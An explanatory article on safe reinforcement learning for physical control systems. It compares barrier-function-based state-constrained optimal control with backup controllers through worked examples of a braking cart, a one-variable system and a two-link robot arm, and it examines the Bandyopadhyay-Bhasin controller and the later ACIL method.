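# State-constrained optimal control versus backup controllers in safe learning systems

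## Keeping a learning controller within limits

A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a machine into commands for its motors, brakes or valves. Engineers usually derive the rule from a mathematical model of the machine. When the model is incomplete, they can use reinforcement learning instead. An algorithm issues commands, records what follows, and adjusts the rule, called the policy, to lower a running cost or, by the convention of computer science, raise a running reward. A bad command does no harm in a simulator, but on a real robot arm, vehicle or chemical plant it can break the machine or injure somebody, and the algorithm has the least data when it starts.

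Engineers have two main ways to run a learning controller safely on real hardware. They can write the physical limits into the optimisation problem itself, so that the policy satisfies them at all times, including while it is learning. Or they can optimise the policy for performance and have a second, trusted controller take over when the system is at risk of violating a limit. Both approaches start from the same control problem.

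### The regulation problem

Optimal regulation means steering a system to a rest point at the lowest total cost in error and control effort. Bandyopadhyay and Bhasin (2022), in *Safe reinforcement learning control for continuous-time nonlinear systems without a backup controller*, state the version with limits like this:

minimise ∫₀^∞ [Q(x) + uᵀRu] dt

subject to dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, and x(t) ∈ C for all t ≥ 0.

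Here x is the state, a list of numbers such as positions and speeds, and u is the input. Q(x) is zero at the rest point and positive everywhere else, so it penalizes error, while the term uᵀRu penalizes effort. The function f describes how the system moves when the input is zero, and g describes how the input acts on it. The constraint set C contains the states the designer allows. With real actuators, the input must also satisfy u ∈ U, where U is the set of inputs the hardware can deliver. These input limits determine which states any controller can keep safe.

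Without the constraint set and the input limits, the solution has a standard form. Let V*(x) be the lowest possible cost from state x onwards. The best input is then u* = −½R⁻¹g(x)ᵀ∇V*(x), which pushes the system towards states with lower remaining cost, and pushes less when R penalises input more heavily. When f is unknown, V* is unknown too, so the algorithm learns a critic to approximate V* and an actor to approximate u*. As long as the critic's estimate of the gradient ∇V* is wrong, the formula gives the wrong input.

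The algorithm also cannot keep the system at rest until its estimates improve. In the scheme of Bandyopadhyay and Bhasin, the critic converges only if the signal is "persistently exciting", meaning that the data must keep varying enough to determine all the unknown weights. A system at its rest point supplies no such data. Exploration therefore takes the system through states that the cost function penalizes, under a policy that nobody has reason to trust yet.

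*The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect in a small simulation of emergency braking. A vehicle approaches a stationary obstacle and can brake at up to 10 m/s². The reward is minus the square of the deceleration, so not braking always gives the highest immediate reward. After 50 training steps, the policy drove the vehicle into states from which a collision was inevitable; after 10,000 steps, its trajectory stayed clear. Only the later policy matters in simulation, but on a road the earlier one would have caused a crash and ended the experiment.

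*State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) divides methods by whether the policy is safe throughout training or only after convergence. Methods that reach a safe policy only after convergence penalise violations during training. This leaves exploration free and learning efficient, but the intermediate policies may be unsafe. Methods that require every intermediate policy to respect the limits need prior knowledge or explore more slowly. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) gives drones in unknown surroundings and machines working near people as cases that need safety throughout training.

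### A limit on every state, or on the average

The word "constraint" has two meanings in this literature. Most constrained reinforcement learning puts a budget on expected cumulative cost. Each step t carries a non-negative cost c(t) for undesirable behaviour, and the policy has to satisfy

E[Σ c(t)] ≤ d,

where the sum runs over one episode (one complete trial) and the expectation over all the episodes that the policy might produce. A state-wise constraint instead requires c(t) ≤ w at every single step of every episode. The condition x(t) ∈ C in the regulation problem is of this second type. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a glass, which it may release only over a stable surface. Careful handling on the next hundred occasions does not repair the glass.

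In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) quantify the gap between the mean cost and the cost of the worst episodes. If 90 episodes out of 100 incur no cost and the other ten incur 100 each, the mean is 10, well within a budget of 25, yet one episode in ten costs four times the budget. They also measured five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks and found that the mean cost of the worst tenth of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget.

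Those multiples need some care, because eight of the nine combinations of algorithm and task that Tetteh and Fleming report also exceeded the budget on average. In the ninth, constrained policy optimisation, an algorithm that limits how far each update may move the policy, had a mean cost of 19, within the budget, but a worst-tenth cost of 139. Its return was 2.9, compared with about 25 for three of the other algorithms, so it had largely stopped doing the task and was still dangerous in its bad episodes.

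Averaging can also hide a violation within a single episode. A cumulative budget allows a large cost at one step if the costs at other steps are low enough. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) treats the case where low costs at other steps cannot offset a high one. Even there, the learner may break the limit while it explores, and the theory bounds the total excess. A robot on a factory floor needs a limit that applies both at every step and from the first day of training, and one does not guarantee the other.

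Yang and colleagues point out that the two kinds of constraint coincide in the special case where the budget is zero. If costs are never negative and must sum to zero, each one must be zero.

### A cart that may not pass 10 metres

Checking at every step that a machine is within its limit is not enough to keep it there, because it may already be moving too fast to stop in time. Suppose a cart on a straight track may not pass the 10-metre mark, and its brakes can slow it by at most 0.5 m/s². Under full braking from speed v, the cart needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, where a is the deceleration. At 2 m/s, this is 4/(2 × 0.5) = 4 metres.

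If the cart is at 6 metres when the brakes go on, it stops exactly at the mark. If it is at 7 metres, it stops at 11. It still has three metres of clear track and will remain within the limit for another two seconds, but it will then cross the mark at 1 m/s even under full braking, and gentler braking would only carry it further. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) similarly notes that a purely geometric collision check can pass a mobile robot whose speed or orientation has already made the collision unavoidable.

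Mathematicians have a name for the states that remain. The viability kernel is the set of all states from which at least one admissible control keeps the system in the constraint set for ever. The definition in *VBOC* (2023), a method for robot arms, makes both kinds of limit explicit:

V = {x₀ ∈ X : there are inputs u₀, u₁, … with xᵢ ∈ X and uᵢ ∈ U for every i}

Here X is the constraint set and time advances in steps. When the cart rolls forward, the kernel consists of the states with s + v² ≤ 10, where s is the position in metres and v the speed in metres per second. When it stands still or rolls back, s ≤ 10 is enough. The state (6 m, 2 m/s) is on the edge of the kernel, and (7 m, 2 m/s) is outside it. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) calls states outside the kernel "unviable". In a deterministic system, the kernel is the same set that other authors call the maximal safe set or the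 maximum feasible region.

The kernel depends on the brakes as much as on the track. With brakes of 1 m/s², the cart would stop in 2 metres, and the state at 7 metres would be safe. In *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021) warn against the common shortcut of assuming that force is unlimited or, almost equivalently, that the controller sets the velocity directly. Either assumption removes the difficulty of stopping in time from the model. The shortcut may be adequate at low speed, but it gives no assurance of safety for a machine with substantial momentum.

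### Proving that a system stays inside

A set is forward invariant under a given controller if the system never leaves it once inside. The cart's kernel is forward invariant under a controller that brakes fully at the edge, but not under one that coasts. A set is control invariant if, from every state in it, at least one available control keeps the system inside, whether or not the running controller uses that control.

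Checking invariance directly would mean following every possible trajectory for ever. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, explain how a theorem of Nagumo reduces the work to a condition at the boundary: a closed set is control invariant exactly when, at each boundary point, some available input makes the system move along the boundary or inwards. A barrier function turns this into arithmetic. It is a function of the state whose value or rate of change serves to prove that the system stays within limits. For the cart rolling forward, Chen and colleagues give the clearance minus the stopping distance, which with the numbers above is

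h = 10 − s − v².

The kernel is the region where h ≥ 0. Since ds/dt = v and dv/dt = u, the rate of change is dh/dt = −v − 2vu. Full braking, u = −0.5, makes this zero, so a cart on the edge of the kernel stays on the edge until it stops. Anything less than full braking makes dh/dt negative, and the cart leaves the kernel. If the controller used the bare clearance h₀ = 10 − s instead of h, the rate of change would be −v, which does not depend on the input. A controller that monitors only h₀ detects the problem only when the cart is at the mark and still moving.

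A second type of function, the barrier Lyapunov function, is zero at the rest point and rises to infinity at the edge of the constraint set instead of changing sign there. For a single variable x confined between −1 and 1, Bandyopadhyay and Bhasin give log(1/(1 − x²)). If a controller keeps this function finite, x cannot reach 1 or −1. Bandyopadhyay and Bhasin add the slope of such a function to the learned control law as a repelling term.

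The cart is an unusually easy case because its kernel can be written in one line. Chen and colleagues note that the standard numerical method, which solves a partial differential equation on a grid of states, typically cannot handle more than about four state dimensions. A robot arm with six joints has twelve (an angle and a speed for each joint). The kernel is therefore unknown for most machines of interest.

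### Two designs

A backup controller lets engineers compute part of the kernel. It is a separate controller trusted to keep the system safe, and for the cart it can be as simple as "brake fully until stopped". Chen and colleagues begin with a small set that is easy to prove invariant, here the cart standing still short of the mark. They then collect all the states from which the backup reaches that set within a fixed time without leaving the constraint set. These states form the recoverable set, which is also control invariant because the system can continue safely under the backup from any state in it.

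How much of the kernel the recoverable set covers depends on the backup. If the backup brakes fully for at least the four seconds that a cart at 2 m/s needs to stop, the set covers the whole kernel at that speed. If the designers instead choose a gentle backup of 0.25 m/s² to protect the load, stopping from 2 m/s takes 8 metres, and the recoverable set at that speed ends at the 2-metre mark. Between 2 and 6 metres the cart is viable but not recoverable by this backup, so a system that relies on it will restrict the learner there unnecessarily.

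In the design with a backup, the learned policy is the nominal controller, and a safety filter sits between it and the machine. Wang and colleagues describe three components: a monitor that checks whether the proposed command preserves safety, a fallback policy, and a rule for intervening. The rule may switch to the fallback outright or compute the safe command closest to the proposed one. Under the second kind of rule, the backup may never drive the machine. In *Braking within Barriers* (2025), which applies the method to vehicles with limited brakes, the backup can serve only to define the invariant set in which the filter must keep the vehicle.

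State-constrained optimal control builds the limits into the problem that the learner solves, without a second controller. The designers try to prove that the resulting policy keeps the constraint set forward invariant throughout learning, however poor the learner's current estimates are. Bandyopadhyay and Bhasin prefer this approach because a trustworthy backup may be hard to construct for a complicated system, and because each switch to the backup departs from the policy that the algorithm is trying to improve, which reduces performance. The main argument for a backup comes from Chen and colleagues. They knew of no general method for guaranteeing that a barrier-function filter can find a safe command under limited inputs unless the designers first have a control invariant set, and a backup is a practical way to get one.

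A system can also combine the designs. *Stable and Safe Reinforcement Learning via a Barrier-Lyapunov Actor-Critic Approach* (2023) builds safety and stability constraints into the policy's training and adds a backup controller for when no command satisfies both constraints.

Neither design can keep the cart within its limits from 7 metres. Yang and colleagues prove in general that a state belongs to the maximum feasible region exactly when some policy can keep the system within the limits forever from that state. Proving that a whole constraint set is forward invariant therefore also proves that a safe control exists at every state in the set. No such proof can be correct for the cart, because its constraint set allows any speed at any position up to 10 metres and its brakes provide 0.5 m/s². The designers have to shrink the set or assume better brakes.

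State-constrained optimal control and backup controllers both depend on the existence of a safe control, but they differ in whether engineers have specified and verified that control before learning starts. With a backup controller, they have done so, at least on the recoverable set, and they can test it in safe conditions first. Without one, they fix the form of the control law in advance, but its weights change while the machine runs. They therefore verify beforehand an argument that covers every value the weights might take, under stated assumptions about the machine.

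## A robot arm that learns without a backup controller

Bandyopadhyay and Bhasin give a safety proof for a controller that learns to bring a robot arm to rest while driving it, with no backup. The control law adds a fixed term to the learned part to push the state away from the edge of the constraint set. The proof has to show that this push is strong enough to keep the state inside the set, however wrong the learned part is.

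### Three complaints about backup controllers

Bandyopadhyay and Bhasin argue that assuming a backup controller exists is restrictive, that designing one is hard, and that switching to one makes the result suboptimal.

In *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Systems with Parametric Uncertainties*, Mahmud, Nivison and colleagues (2020) study a learner that controls a system whose equations contain unknown constants. Their stability proof applies only once the learner has enough data to determine those constants. They assume that, until then, a fallback controller can keep the system's trajectories inside a known bounded set without using the constants' values. Engineers would therefore need a controller that works before anyone has identified the system. If they have none, Mahmud and colleagues suggest learning one online, which requires a further assumption about the data.

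Mahmud and colleagues also argue that the assumption is not very restrictive in practice. In their two simulated examples, the learner had enough data after times of the order of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶, so they saw no need for a separate controller. However, a real controller that reads its sensors every millisecond would have taken only one reading by then.

*Stable and Safe Reinforcement Learning via a Barrier-Lyapunov Actor-Critic Approach*, the hybrid scheme that adds a backup to a constrained learner, shows how hard a backup is to design. The backup solves its own optimisation problem, with barrier conditions as constraints and an extra term that discourages large departures from equilibrium. Engineers have to choose its coefficients, reference signal and switching condition again for each new machine, because all three depend on the system. Removing the backup, though, requires a proof that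 a safe input is always available without it.

### Deriving the control law

Earlier methods could already learn under state limits without switching controllers. Mahmud and colleagues stretch the coordinates so that the limits lie at infinity, while another approach adds a barrier function to the running cost. *Lagrangian-based online safe reinforcement learning for state-constrained systems* (2023), a follow-up to the robot-arm work, lists a drawback of each. Stretching works only when the constraint set is a box, with a separate lower and upper limit for each state variable. Adding a barrier to the cost works only if the optimal cost V* still has a continuous gradient, which may not hold for some systems and some constraint sets.

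Bandyopadhyay and Bhasin leave the cost alone and restrict how fast a barrier Lyapunov function B may change:

dB/dt = ∇B(x)ᵀ[f(x) + g(x)u] ≤ 0.

This keeps B finite, and so keeps the state within its limits, but it is stricter than safety requires. For example, a single variable that must stay between −1 and 1 could never move away from the rest point, even from 0.1 to 0.2.

The next step uses the Hamiltonian, which adds the cost that the system is incurring now to the rate at which the remaining cost V is changing:

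H = Q(x) + uᵀRu + ∇Vᵀ[f(x) + g(x)u].

Without a constraint, the best input at each state is the one that minimises H. To include the constraint, Bandyopadhyay and Bhasin add dB/dt to H, multiplied by a number λ ≥ 0, the Lagrange multiplier:

L = Q(x) + uᵀRu + (∇V + λ∇B)ᵀ[f(x) + g(x)u].

The derivative of L with respect to u is 2Ru + gᵀ(∇V + λ∇B). Setting it to zero gives

u = −½R⁻¹gᵀ(∇V + λ∇B).

When λ = 0, this is the ordinary optimal regulation law. The additional term, −½λR⁻¹gᵀ∇B, pushes the state towards lower values of B to the extent that the input can.

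The theory of constrained optimisation also determines λ, which should be zero wherever the ordinary law already keeps B from rising, and elsewhere just large enough to hold B constant. Almubarak, Theodorou and Sadegh (2021), in *HJB Based Optimal Safe Control Using Control Barrier Functions*, derive a multiplier of this kind for a known system. The formula contains both f and the gradient of V, which a learner that starts without a model does not have.

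Bandyopadhyay and Bhasin therefore make λ a positive constant and choose it before training. This keeps the control law simple, but the law no longer exactly solves the constrained problem, because the barrier term acts even where the learned part would have been safe without it. They acknowledge that a multiplier taken from the optimality conditions might bring the controller closer to the optimum. A doctoral thesis on the same line of work, *Lagrangian Methods for Learning-Based Constrained Optimal Control*, states more directly that static multipliers can make a system overly conservative and its performance suboptimal. The design was meant to avoid the suboptimality of a backup controller, but the constant multiplier introduces another source of it. The follow-up paper replaces the constant with an online estimate that varies with the state.

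### Actor, critic and identifier

The law still contains the unknown gradient ∇V. The learner approximates V by Wᵀφ(x), where φ is a list of functions the designers supply and W is a list of weights the learner adjusts. It keeps two estimates of W, one for the critic and one for the actor.

The critic tries to satisfy an equation that holds for the true V under the optimal input:

Q(x) + uᵀRu + ∇Vᵀ(dx/dt) = 0.

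Along an optimal path, the remaining cost falls as fast as the system incurs cost. If the critic's weights are wrong, its estimate of the remaining cost changes at a different rate, and the critic adjusts its weights to reduce the difference. To compute that difference, it needs dx/dt, which depends on the unknown dynamics f. A third network, the identifier, estimates f and improves the estimate by comparing its predictions with the measured states.

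The actor puts its own weights into the control law:

u = −½R⁻¹gᵀ(∇φᵀŴₐ + λ∇B).

The actor's weights Ŵₐ follow the critic's, but a projection step keeps them within bounds the designers set in advance. The barrier term has no learned weights. The designers choose B, R and λ and must know g, the effect of the input on the system, so the term has its full strength from the start of training.

This actor-critic-identifier architecture predates the safety work, and engineers still use it without a barrier. *An Actor-Critic-Identifier Control Design for Increasing Energy Efficiency of Automated Electric Vehicles* (2026) uses the same control law with λ = 0. *Safe Adaptive Feedback Control via Barrier States* (2026) builds on the same actor-critic scheme but includes the barrier as an additional state variable.

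Bandyopadhyay and Bhasin prove that if the data are persistently exciting and the learning gains satisfy certain inequalities, the state and the weight errors eventually stay within a bounded region around zero. The size of that region depends partly on how well the networks can represent V. They do not prove that the learned policy becomes exactly optimal. Safety requires a separate proof, which has to hold even before the weights are accurate.

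### Why the state stays inside

A system with one state variable shows how the safety proof works. Let dx/dt = f(x) + u, with x confined between −1 and 1, R = g = 1 and B = log(1/(1 − x²)). The slope of B is

B′(x) = 2x/(1 − x²),

which is zero at the rest point and grows without limit as x approaches 1 or −1.

Write d for the drift plus the learned term, that is, f(x) minus half the estimated slope of V. Suppose that d never exceeds 2 in size, whatever the weights are. Substituting the control law into the system gives

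dx/dt = d − ½λB′(x).

B changes at the rate B′(x) times dx/dt, so

dB/dt = B′d − ½λ(B′)² ≤ |B′| (2 − ½λ|B′|).

The right-hand side is negative once |B′| exceeds 4/λ. For λ = 1, |B′| reaches 4 at |x| = (√17 − 1)/4, or about 0.78. Beyond that point B falls, so a state that starts within 0.78 of the rest point stays there, and a state that starts at 0.9 moves inwards. For λ = 4, |B′| only has to reach 1, which it does at |x| = √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

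The table gives the worst case, in which the drift and the learned term together push outwards with their full strength of 2.

| x | Slope of B | Barrier input, λ = 1 | Velocity, λ = 1 | Barrier input, λ = 4 | Velocity, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.4 | −0.2 | +1.8 | −0.8 | +1.2 |
| 0.41 | 1.0 | −0.5 | +1.5 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.78 | 4.0 | −2.0 | 0.0 | −8.0 | −6.0 |
| 0.90 | 9.5 | −4.7 | −2.7 | −18.9 | −16.9 |
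| 0.99 | 99.5 | −49.7 | −47.7 | −199.0 | −197.0 |

With λ = 1, the state can still drift outwards at 0.41, where dB/dt is positive. The law was derived from the condition dB/dt ≤ 0, but the fixed multiplier enforces that condition only when the state is close enough to the edge, which is sufficient for safety.

The argument holds even if the weights are wrong, as long as they are bounded, which the projection step ensures. A continuous drift is always bounded on a closed and bounded constraint set. The designers can conclude that x stays inside the set without knowing the bound. If d could reach 20 instead of 2, the balance point for λ = 1 would move from 0.78 to about 0.98, which is still below 1. They need the bound only to work out how much margin is left.

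A larger λ increases the margin but restricts the learned policy. With λ = 100 in this example, the balance point is at 0.02. The barrier input near the rest point is then about −100x, so a learned term no larger than 2 can barely move the system. This is safe, but the learner can explore very little, and the critic needs varied data to converge.

For a system with several state variables, the same calculation gives

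dB/dt ≤ ‖∇B‖ (D − ½λμ‖∇B‖),

where D bounds the drift plus the learned term and μ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix gR⁻¹gᵀ. This eigenvalue measures how strongly the input acts in the direction where it acts least. In the scalar example it was 1. If μ is zero, the negative part disappears, and the inequality no longer shows that B falls anywhere.

The general proof also needs a constant γ for which γ‖∇B‖ ≥ B, to turn a limit on ‖∇B‖ into a limit on B. This loosens the guarantee. The follow-up paper gives γ = 0.5 for the scalar barrier used here, so with λ = 1 the guaranteed bound on |x| is about 0.93 instead of 0.78.

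### The input that the proof requires

At x = 0.99, the barrier term alone is about −50 for λ = 1 and −199 for λ = 4. The proof assumes that the actuator delivers whatever input the formula gives, so the proof does not hold if the input is limited.

The system may still be safe under such a limit, but proving that takes another argument. Suppose the drift is 2, directed outwards, and the learned term is zero. An actuator that can deliver up to 5 can push the state back from 0.99, even though the formula gives 50. One that can deliver only 1 leaves a net outward velocity of 1, and x crosses its limit whatever the value of λ. Safety depends on whether the actuator is stronger than the drift, and the proof does not compare the two. Bandyopadhyay and Bhasin leave limits on actuation to future work.

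Almubarak and colleagues note that a different penalty on effort, one that produces a hyperbolic tangent in the control law, can keep the command within the actuator's range. But their definition of a barrier function also requires that, at every state in the set, some input within that range satisfies the safety condition, and the designers have to establish this separately. No control law can meet this requirement for the cart at 7 metres.

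With a steep barrier, the time between controller updates also matters. The proof assumes that the input varies continuously, but a digital controller holds each command until its next update. If it held an input of −50 for 0.05 seconds, x would move by about −2.5, from 0.99 to beyond the opposite edge of the constraint set.

### The simulated arm

Bandyopadhyay and Bhasin tested the controller in simulation on a two-link arm with a motor torque at each joint. The state consists of two joint angles and two joint speeds. The model includes friction at both joints but no gravity, as if the arm moved in a horizontal plane. The running cost is the sum of the squared states and the squared torques.

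All four states had to stay between −5 and 5, in radians for the angles and radians per second for the speeds. The angle limits are wide for an arm, allowing about 286 degrees of rotation in either direction. The barrier function was the sum of log(25/(25 − xᵢ²)) over the four states. The critic had 30 hidden neurons and the identifier five, and all the weights started at random values between −1 and 1. Bandyopadhyay and Bhasin set λ to 100 to give the bound on B in their proof a reasonable size.

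All four states stayed within their limits, and the identifier's error fell to nearly zero. For comparison, Bandyopadhyay and Bhasin ran the original actor-critic-identifier method, which has no barrier term, with learning settings similar in magnitude to those in its original paper. Its states exceeded the limits during the first two seconds of training, while those under the constrained controller stayed well inside.

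The comparison is fair but limited. The two learners share an architecture and differ mainly in the barrier term, and the violation came early in training, when the weights were still poor. But nothing in the unconstrained learner's design keeps it within the limits, so it was an easy baseline to beat. Bandyopadhyay and Bhasin did not run a controller with a backup, so the simulation does not test their complaint that backups make the result suboptimal. Testing that would have required comparing the accumulated cost of both designs on the same arm with the same limits.

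### The arm does not satisfy the proof's assumptions

The proof requires μ, the smallest eigenvalue of gR⁻¹gᵀ, to be positive, and the follow-up paper lists this as an assumption throughout the constraint set. The arm does not satisfy this condition. Bandyopadhyay and Bhasin do not report this; it is an inference from the example's equations that takes only a few lines to check.

A torque changes the speed of a joint directly, but it changes the angle only by way of the speed. With the two angles first in the state and the two speeds after them, the matrix g has two rows of zeros above M⁻¹, the inverse of the arm's inertia matrix. Since R is the identity,

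gR⁻¹gᵀ = [ 0 0 ; 0 M⁻² ],

where each entry is a two-by-two block. This is a four-by-four matrix of rank two, so its smallest eigenvalue is zero. More generally, the rank of gR⁻¹gᵀ cannot exceed the number of inputs, so any machine with fewer inputs than states fails the assumption. Nearly every robot arm is in this position, because each joint contributes an angle and a speed but usually has one motor.

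The control law has the same gap. The angle barriers are part of B, but they have no effect on the motors. The barrier term contains gᵀ∇B, and the zeros in g remove the angle part of ∇B, leaving only M⁻¹ times the slope of B with respect to the speeds. If the first joint turns at 1 rad/s, the barrier torque is the same whether its angle is 0 or 4.9 radians, a tenth of a radian from the limit, because neither M nor the speed part of B depends on that angle.

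At low speeds, with λ = 100 and limits of 5, the speed barriers produce a torque of about −4M⁻¹ times the joint speeds, which acts much like extra friction. This damping probably helped keep the simulated angles within bounds, along with the joints' own friction, the wide limits and the learned policy's pull towards the rest point. None of these guarantees that the angles will stay within bounds. For example, a joint turning steadily at 1 rad/s covers 5 radians in five seconds, although its speed stays well below the limit.

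The stability result does not fill the gap, because its proof takes several constants from the safety theorem. One of these bounds a term that contains ∇B, and that bound holds only if the state stays away from the edge.

A different barrier function would not fix this. The follow-up paper also assumes that ∇Bᵀg is non-zero everywhere inside the constraint set except at the rest point. No B can satisfy this for an arm, although the paper suggests that designers can construct one that does. If the two angles are held at any allowed values and only the speeds vary, B goes to infinity as the speeds approach the edge of the set. It therefore has a minimum somewhere in between, where its slope with respect to the speeds is zero, which makes ∇Bᵀg zero too. With the barrier used in the simulation, this happens whenever the arm is standing still away from its rest point.

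According to the follow-up paper, a condition on the drift can replace this assumption. That condition may be enough to show that a safe input exists, but it does not add the angles to a control law with a fixed λ.

Part of the difficulty comes from the box itself, as it did with the cart. A joint that is at 5 radians and still turning outwards leaves the set immediately, whatever the torque, so the closed box does not satisfy Nagumo's condition. A joint at 4.9 radians moving outwards at 4 rad/s can still stop in time, but it needs a deceleration of 80 rad/s². At that speed, the required deceleration grows without limit as the remaining angle shrinks.

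Almubarak and colleagues deal with this case by means of high-order barrier functions. When the input does not appear in the rate of change of a barrier function, they build a second function from the first and its rate of change, and repeat the step until the input appears. For a joint that may not pass 5 radians, start with h = 5 − q, where q is the angle and v its speed. The rate of change of h is −v, which contains no torque. Now require, for example,

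2(5 − q) − v ≥ 0.

The rate of change of this expression contains dv/dt, which the torque affects directly. The condition allows 2 rad/s at 4 radians but only 0.2 rad/s at 4.9 radians, so it excludes the dangerous corner of the box, much as subtracting the stopping distance did for the cart. However, the algorithm of Almubarak and colleagues guarantees a safe optimal policy only if it starts from one that is already safe and stabilises the system, so the engineers again have to find a trustworthy controller before optimising.

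## Later controllers that build the constraint into learning

The fixed multiplier in the robot-arm controller pushes the state away from its limits even where the learned policy is already moving it to safety. Bandyopadhyay and Bhasin tried to reduce this unnecessary push in *Lagrangian-based online safe reinforcement learning for state-constrained systems* by using a multiplier that varies with the state. They call their method Actor-Critic-Identifier-Lagrangian (ACIL).

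### A multiplier that depends on the state

The running cost is now Q(x) + ½uᵀRu. The extra half removes the factor ½ from the control law, which becomes

u = −R⁻¹gᵀ(∇V + λ∇B).

With this input, the barrier Lyapunov function B changes at the rate

dB/dt = ∇Bᵀ(f − gR⁻¹gᵀ∇V) − λ ∇BᵀgR⁻¹gᵀ∇B.

The first term is the rate at which B would change if the controller used only the performance part of the law. The multiplier should be zero when that rate is zero or negative, and otherwise just large enough to make the two terms cancel:

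λ = max(0, ∇Bᵀ(f − gR⁻¹gᵀ∇V) / (∇BᵀgR⁻¹gᵀ∇B)).

The denominator measures how strongly the input can act on B. It vanishes wherever gᵀ∇B = 0, and the fraction then has no value. At the rest point this does no harm, because ∇B is zero there and B is at its minimum, so the ACIL paper sets λ = 0. Everywhere else inside the constraint set, the paper assumes that gᵀ∇B is non-zero. It can then write down an input that holds B constant:

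u = −gᵀ∇B (∇Bᵀf) / ‖gᵀ∇B‖².

This proves that the constrained problem has a solution, but engineers could not use the formula as a backup controller because it contains the unknown drift f.

A robot arm standing still away from its rest point violates the assumption. Even so, the new multiplier repairs one defect of the fixed one, which left the joint angles out of the control law. Take a single joint with unit inertia and no friction, so that dq/dt = v and dv/dt = u, with limits of 5 on the angle q and the speed v and the same logarithmic barriers as before. When the exact multiplier is active, it holds B constant, and for this joint that means

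u = −q(25 − v²)/(25 − q²).

The control law again depends on the angle. At 4.9 radians and 1 rad/s, the formula gives a deceleration of about 119 rad/s², compared with about 11 rad/s² at 4 radians. Stopping within the last 0.1 radians would take only 5 rad/s². The extra deceleration serves to satisfy the condition dB/dt ≤ 0, which forbids any rise in B, even a harmless one.

As the joint slows, λ grows without limit while the torque stays finite, so a digital controller divides one very small number by another. The ACIL safety proof does not cover this joint anyway, because it still requires the rank condition on gR⁻¹gᵀ that the two-link arm did not meet.

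### Why the learner cannot simply insert its estimates

The formula for λ contains f and ∇V, and the learner has only estimates of both. The ACIL paper shows that computing λ from the current estimates can fail early in training, when B is rising but the estimates imply that it is falling.

In a one-variable example, x must stay between −1 and 1, with g = R = 1 and B = log(1/(1 − x²)). The true drift is 2x, but the identifier currently estimates it as 0.5x, and the actor estimates the slope of V as x. On these estimates, the state moves inwards at 0.5x − x = −0.5x, so the estimated multiplier is zero. The state actually moves outwards at 2x − x = x, and if it starts at 0.5, it reaches the boundary after ln 2 ≈ 0.69 seconds. The slope of B grows without limit as the state approaches the boundary, but has no effect because the control law multiplies it by zero.

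The correct multiplier for this policy is (1 − x²)/2, which would have held the state in place. If the actor had also been correct, the system would have needed no barrier, because for a drift of 2x the optimal slope is at least 4x for any state cost Q, which pulls the state inwards on its own. The barrier matters most when the learner's estimates are poor, but the naive multiplier relies on those estimates.

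The ACIL paper makes two changes. It replaces max(0, z) by a smooth function that never lies below it, such as the softplus function

σ(z) = k ln(1 + exp(z/k)),

which equals k ln 2 at z = 0 and approaches max(0, z) as k shrinks. It also adds a constant:

λ̂ = σ(Ĉ / (∇BᵀgR⁻¹gᵀ∇B + k_b)) + 2σ(0)M/m + k_o.

Here Ĉ is the estimated rate of change of B without the barrier term, and m and M are lower and upper bounds on the eigenvalues of gR⁻¹gᵀ. The designers choose the small positive numbers k, k_b and k_o, and k_b also keeps the denominator away from zero.

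The constant is what makes the method safe. Since σ is never negative, λ̂ never falls below 2σ(0)M/m + k_o, and the argument for a fixed multiplier works with that value. The paper proves that B never exceeds the larger of its starting value and

γχ / (k_o m),

where γ is the constant that links B to its slope and χ collects the bounds on the drift and the learned weights. The paper recommends keeping k_o close to zero so that λ̂ resembles the exact multiplier. But the guaranteed bound on B grows as k_o shrinks, so the designers give up guaranteed margin for performance, as they did when they chose a fixed λ.

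The scalar example is simple enough to quantify this trade-off. Let Q = 6x², for which the optimal slope is 6x and the lowest possible cost from x = 0.5 is 0.75. With k = k_o = 0.1 and k_b = 0.01, the constant in λ̂ is about 0.24. The first column of results assumes that the learner has the correct drift and slope. The other two columns assume that the actor still uses the slope x, and they show what happens to the state when it starts at x = 0.5.

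| Multiplier | Cost, all estimates correct | Wrong slope, drift estimate 0.5x | Wrong slope, drift estimate correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive estimate | 0.750 | leaves the set | stays at 0.5 |
| ACIL estimate | 0.754 | settles near 0.69 | settles near 0.05 |
| Fixed at 0.24 | 0.754 | settles near 0.72 | settles near 0.72 |
| Fixed at 1 | 0.803 | returns to 0 | returns to 0 |
| Fixed at 100 | 14.9 | returns to 0 | returns to 0 |

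A large fixed multiplier greatly worsens performance once the policy is good. ACIL does little better than a small fixed multiplier when both estimates are wrong. Its advantage appears when the identifier has learned the drift but the actor has not yet learned a good policy.

The ACIL paper reports that, in simulations on two systems covering convex and non-convex constraint sets, ACIL accumulates a lower total cost than comparable methods. It attributes this to the barrier term fading where the learned policy is already safe. The table supports that explanation but also shows that the size of any advantage over a constant-gain method depends heavily on that method's gain. The saving in this example would be 6 per cent against a fixed multiplier of 1 and 95 per cent against a multiplier of 100.

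### What ACIL needs at the start

The robot-arm controller used a neural network to identify the drift. ACIL requires more structure in the drift, which must have the form Y(x)θ, where the designers know the functions in Y but not the constants in θ. For a mechanical system, this might mean knowing that friction is proportional to speed without knowing the coefficient. The designers must also know g, the eigenvalue bounds m and M, and a bound on the size of the ideal weights, and they need sensors for every state variable.

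In return, the critic depends less on the machine constantly moving. With a model, the algorithm can calculate the critic's error at any state, including states the machine has not visited. At each instant, ACIL picks several virtual states inside the constraint set and also uses the errors there to update the critic. Engineers can check during operation whether these points provide enough information, and add more if they do not. The older condition, persistent excitation, is difficult to check this way. The accuracy of the virtual errors depends on the estimated drift, so the identifier still has to learn from real motion.

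ACIL can start without a stabilising policy, as long as the actor's weights are within the projection bounds and the initial state is inside the constraint set. Almubarak and colleagues' offline method uses the same multiplier but has to start from a safe and stabilising policy.

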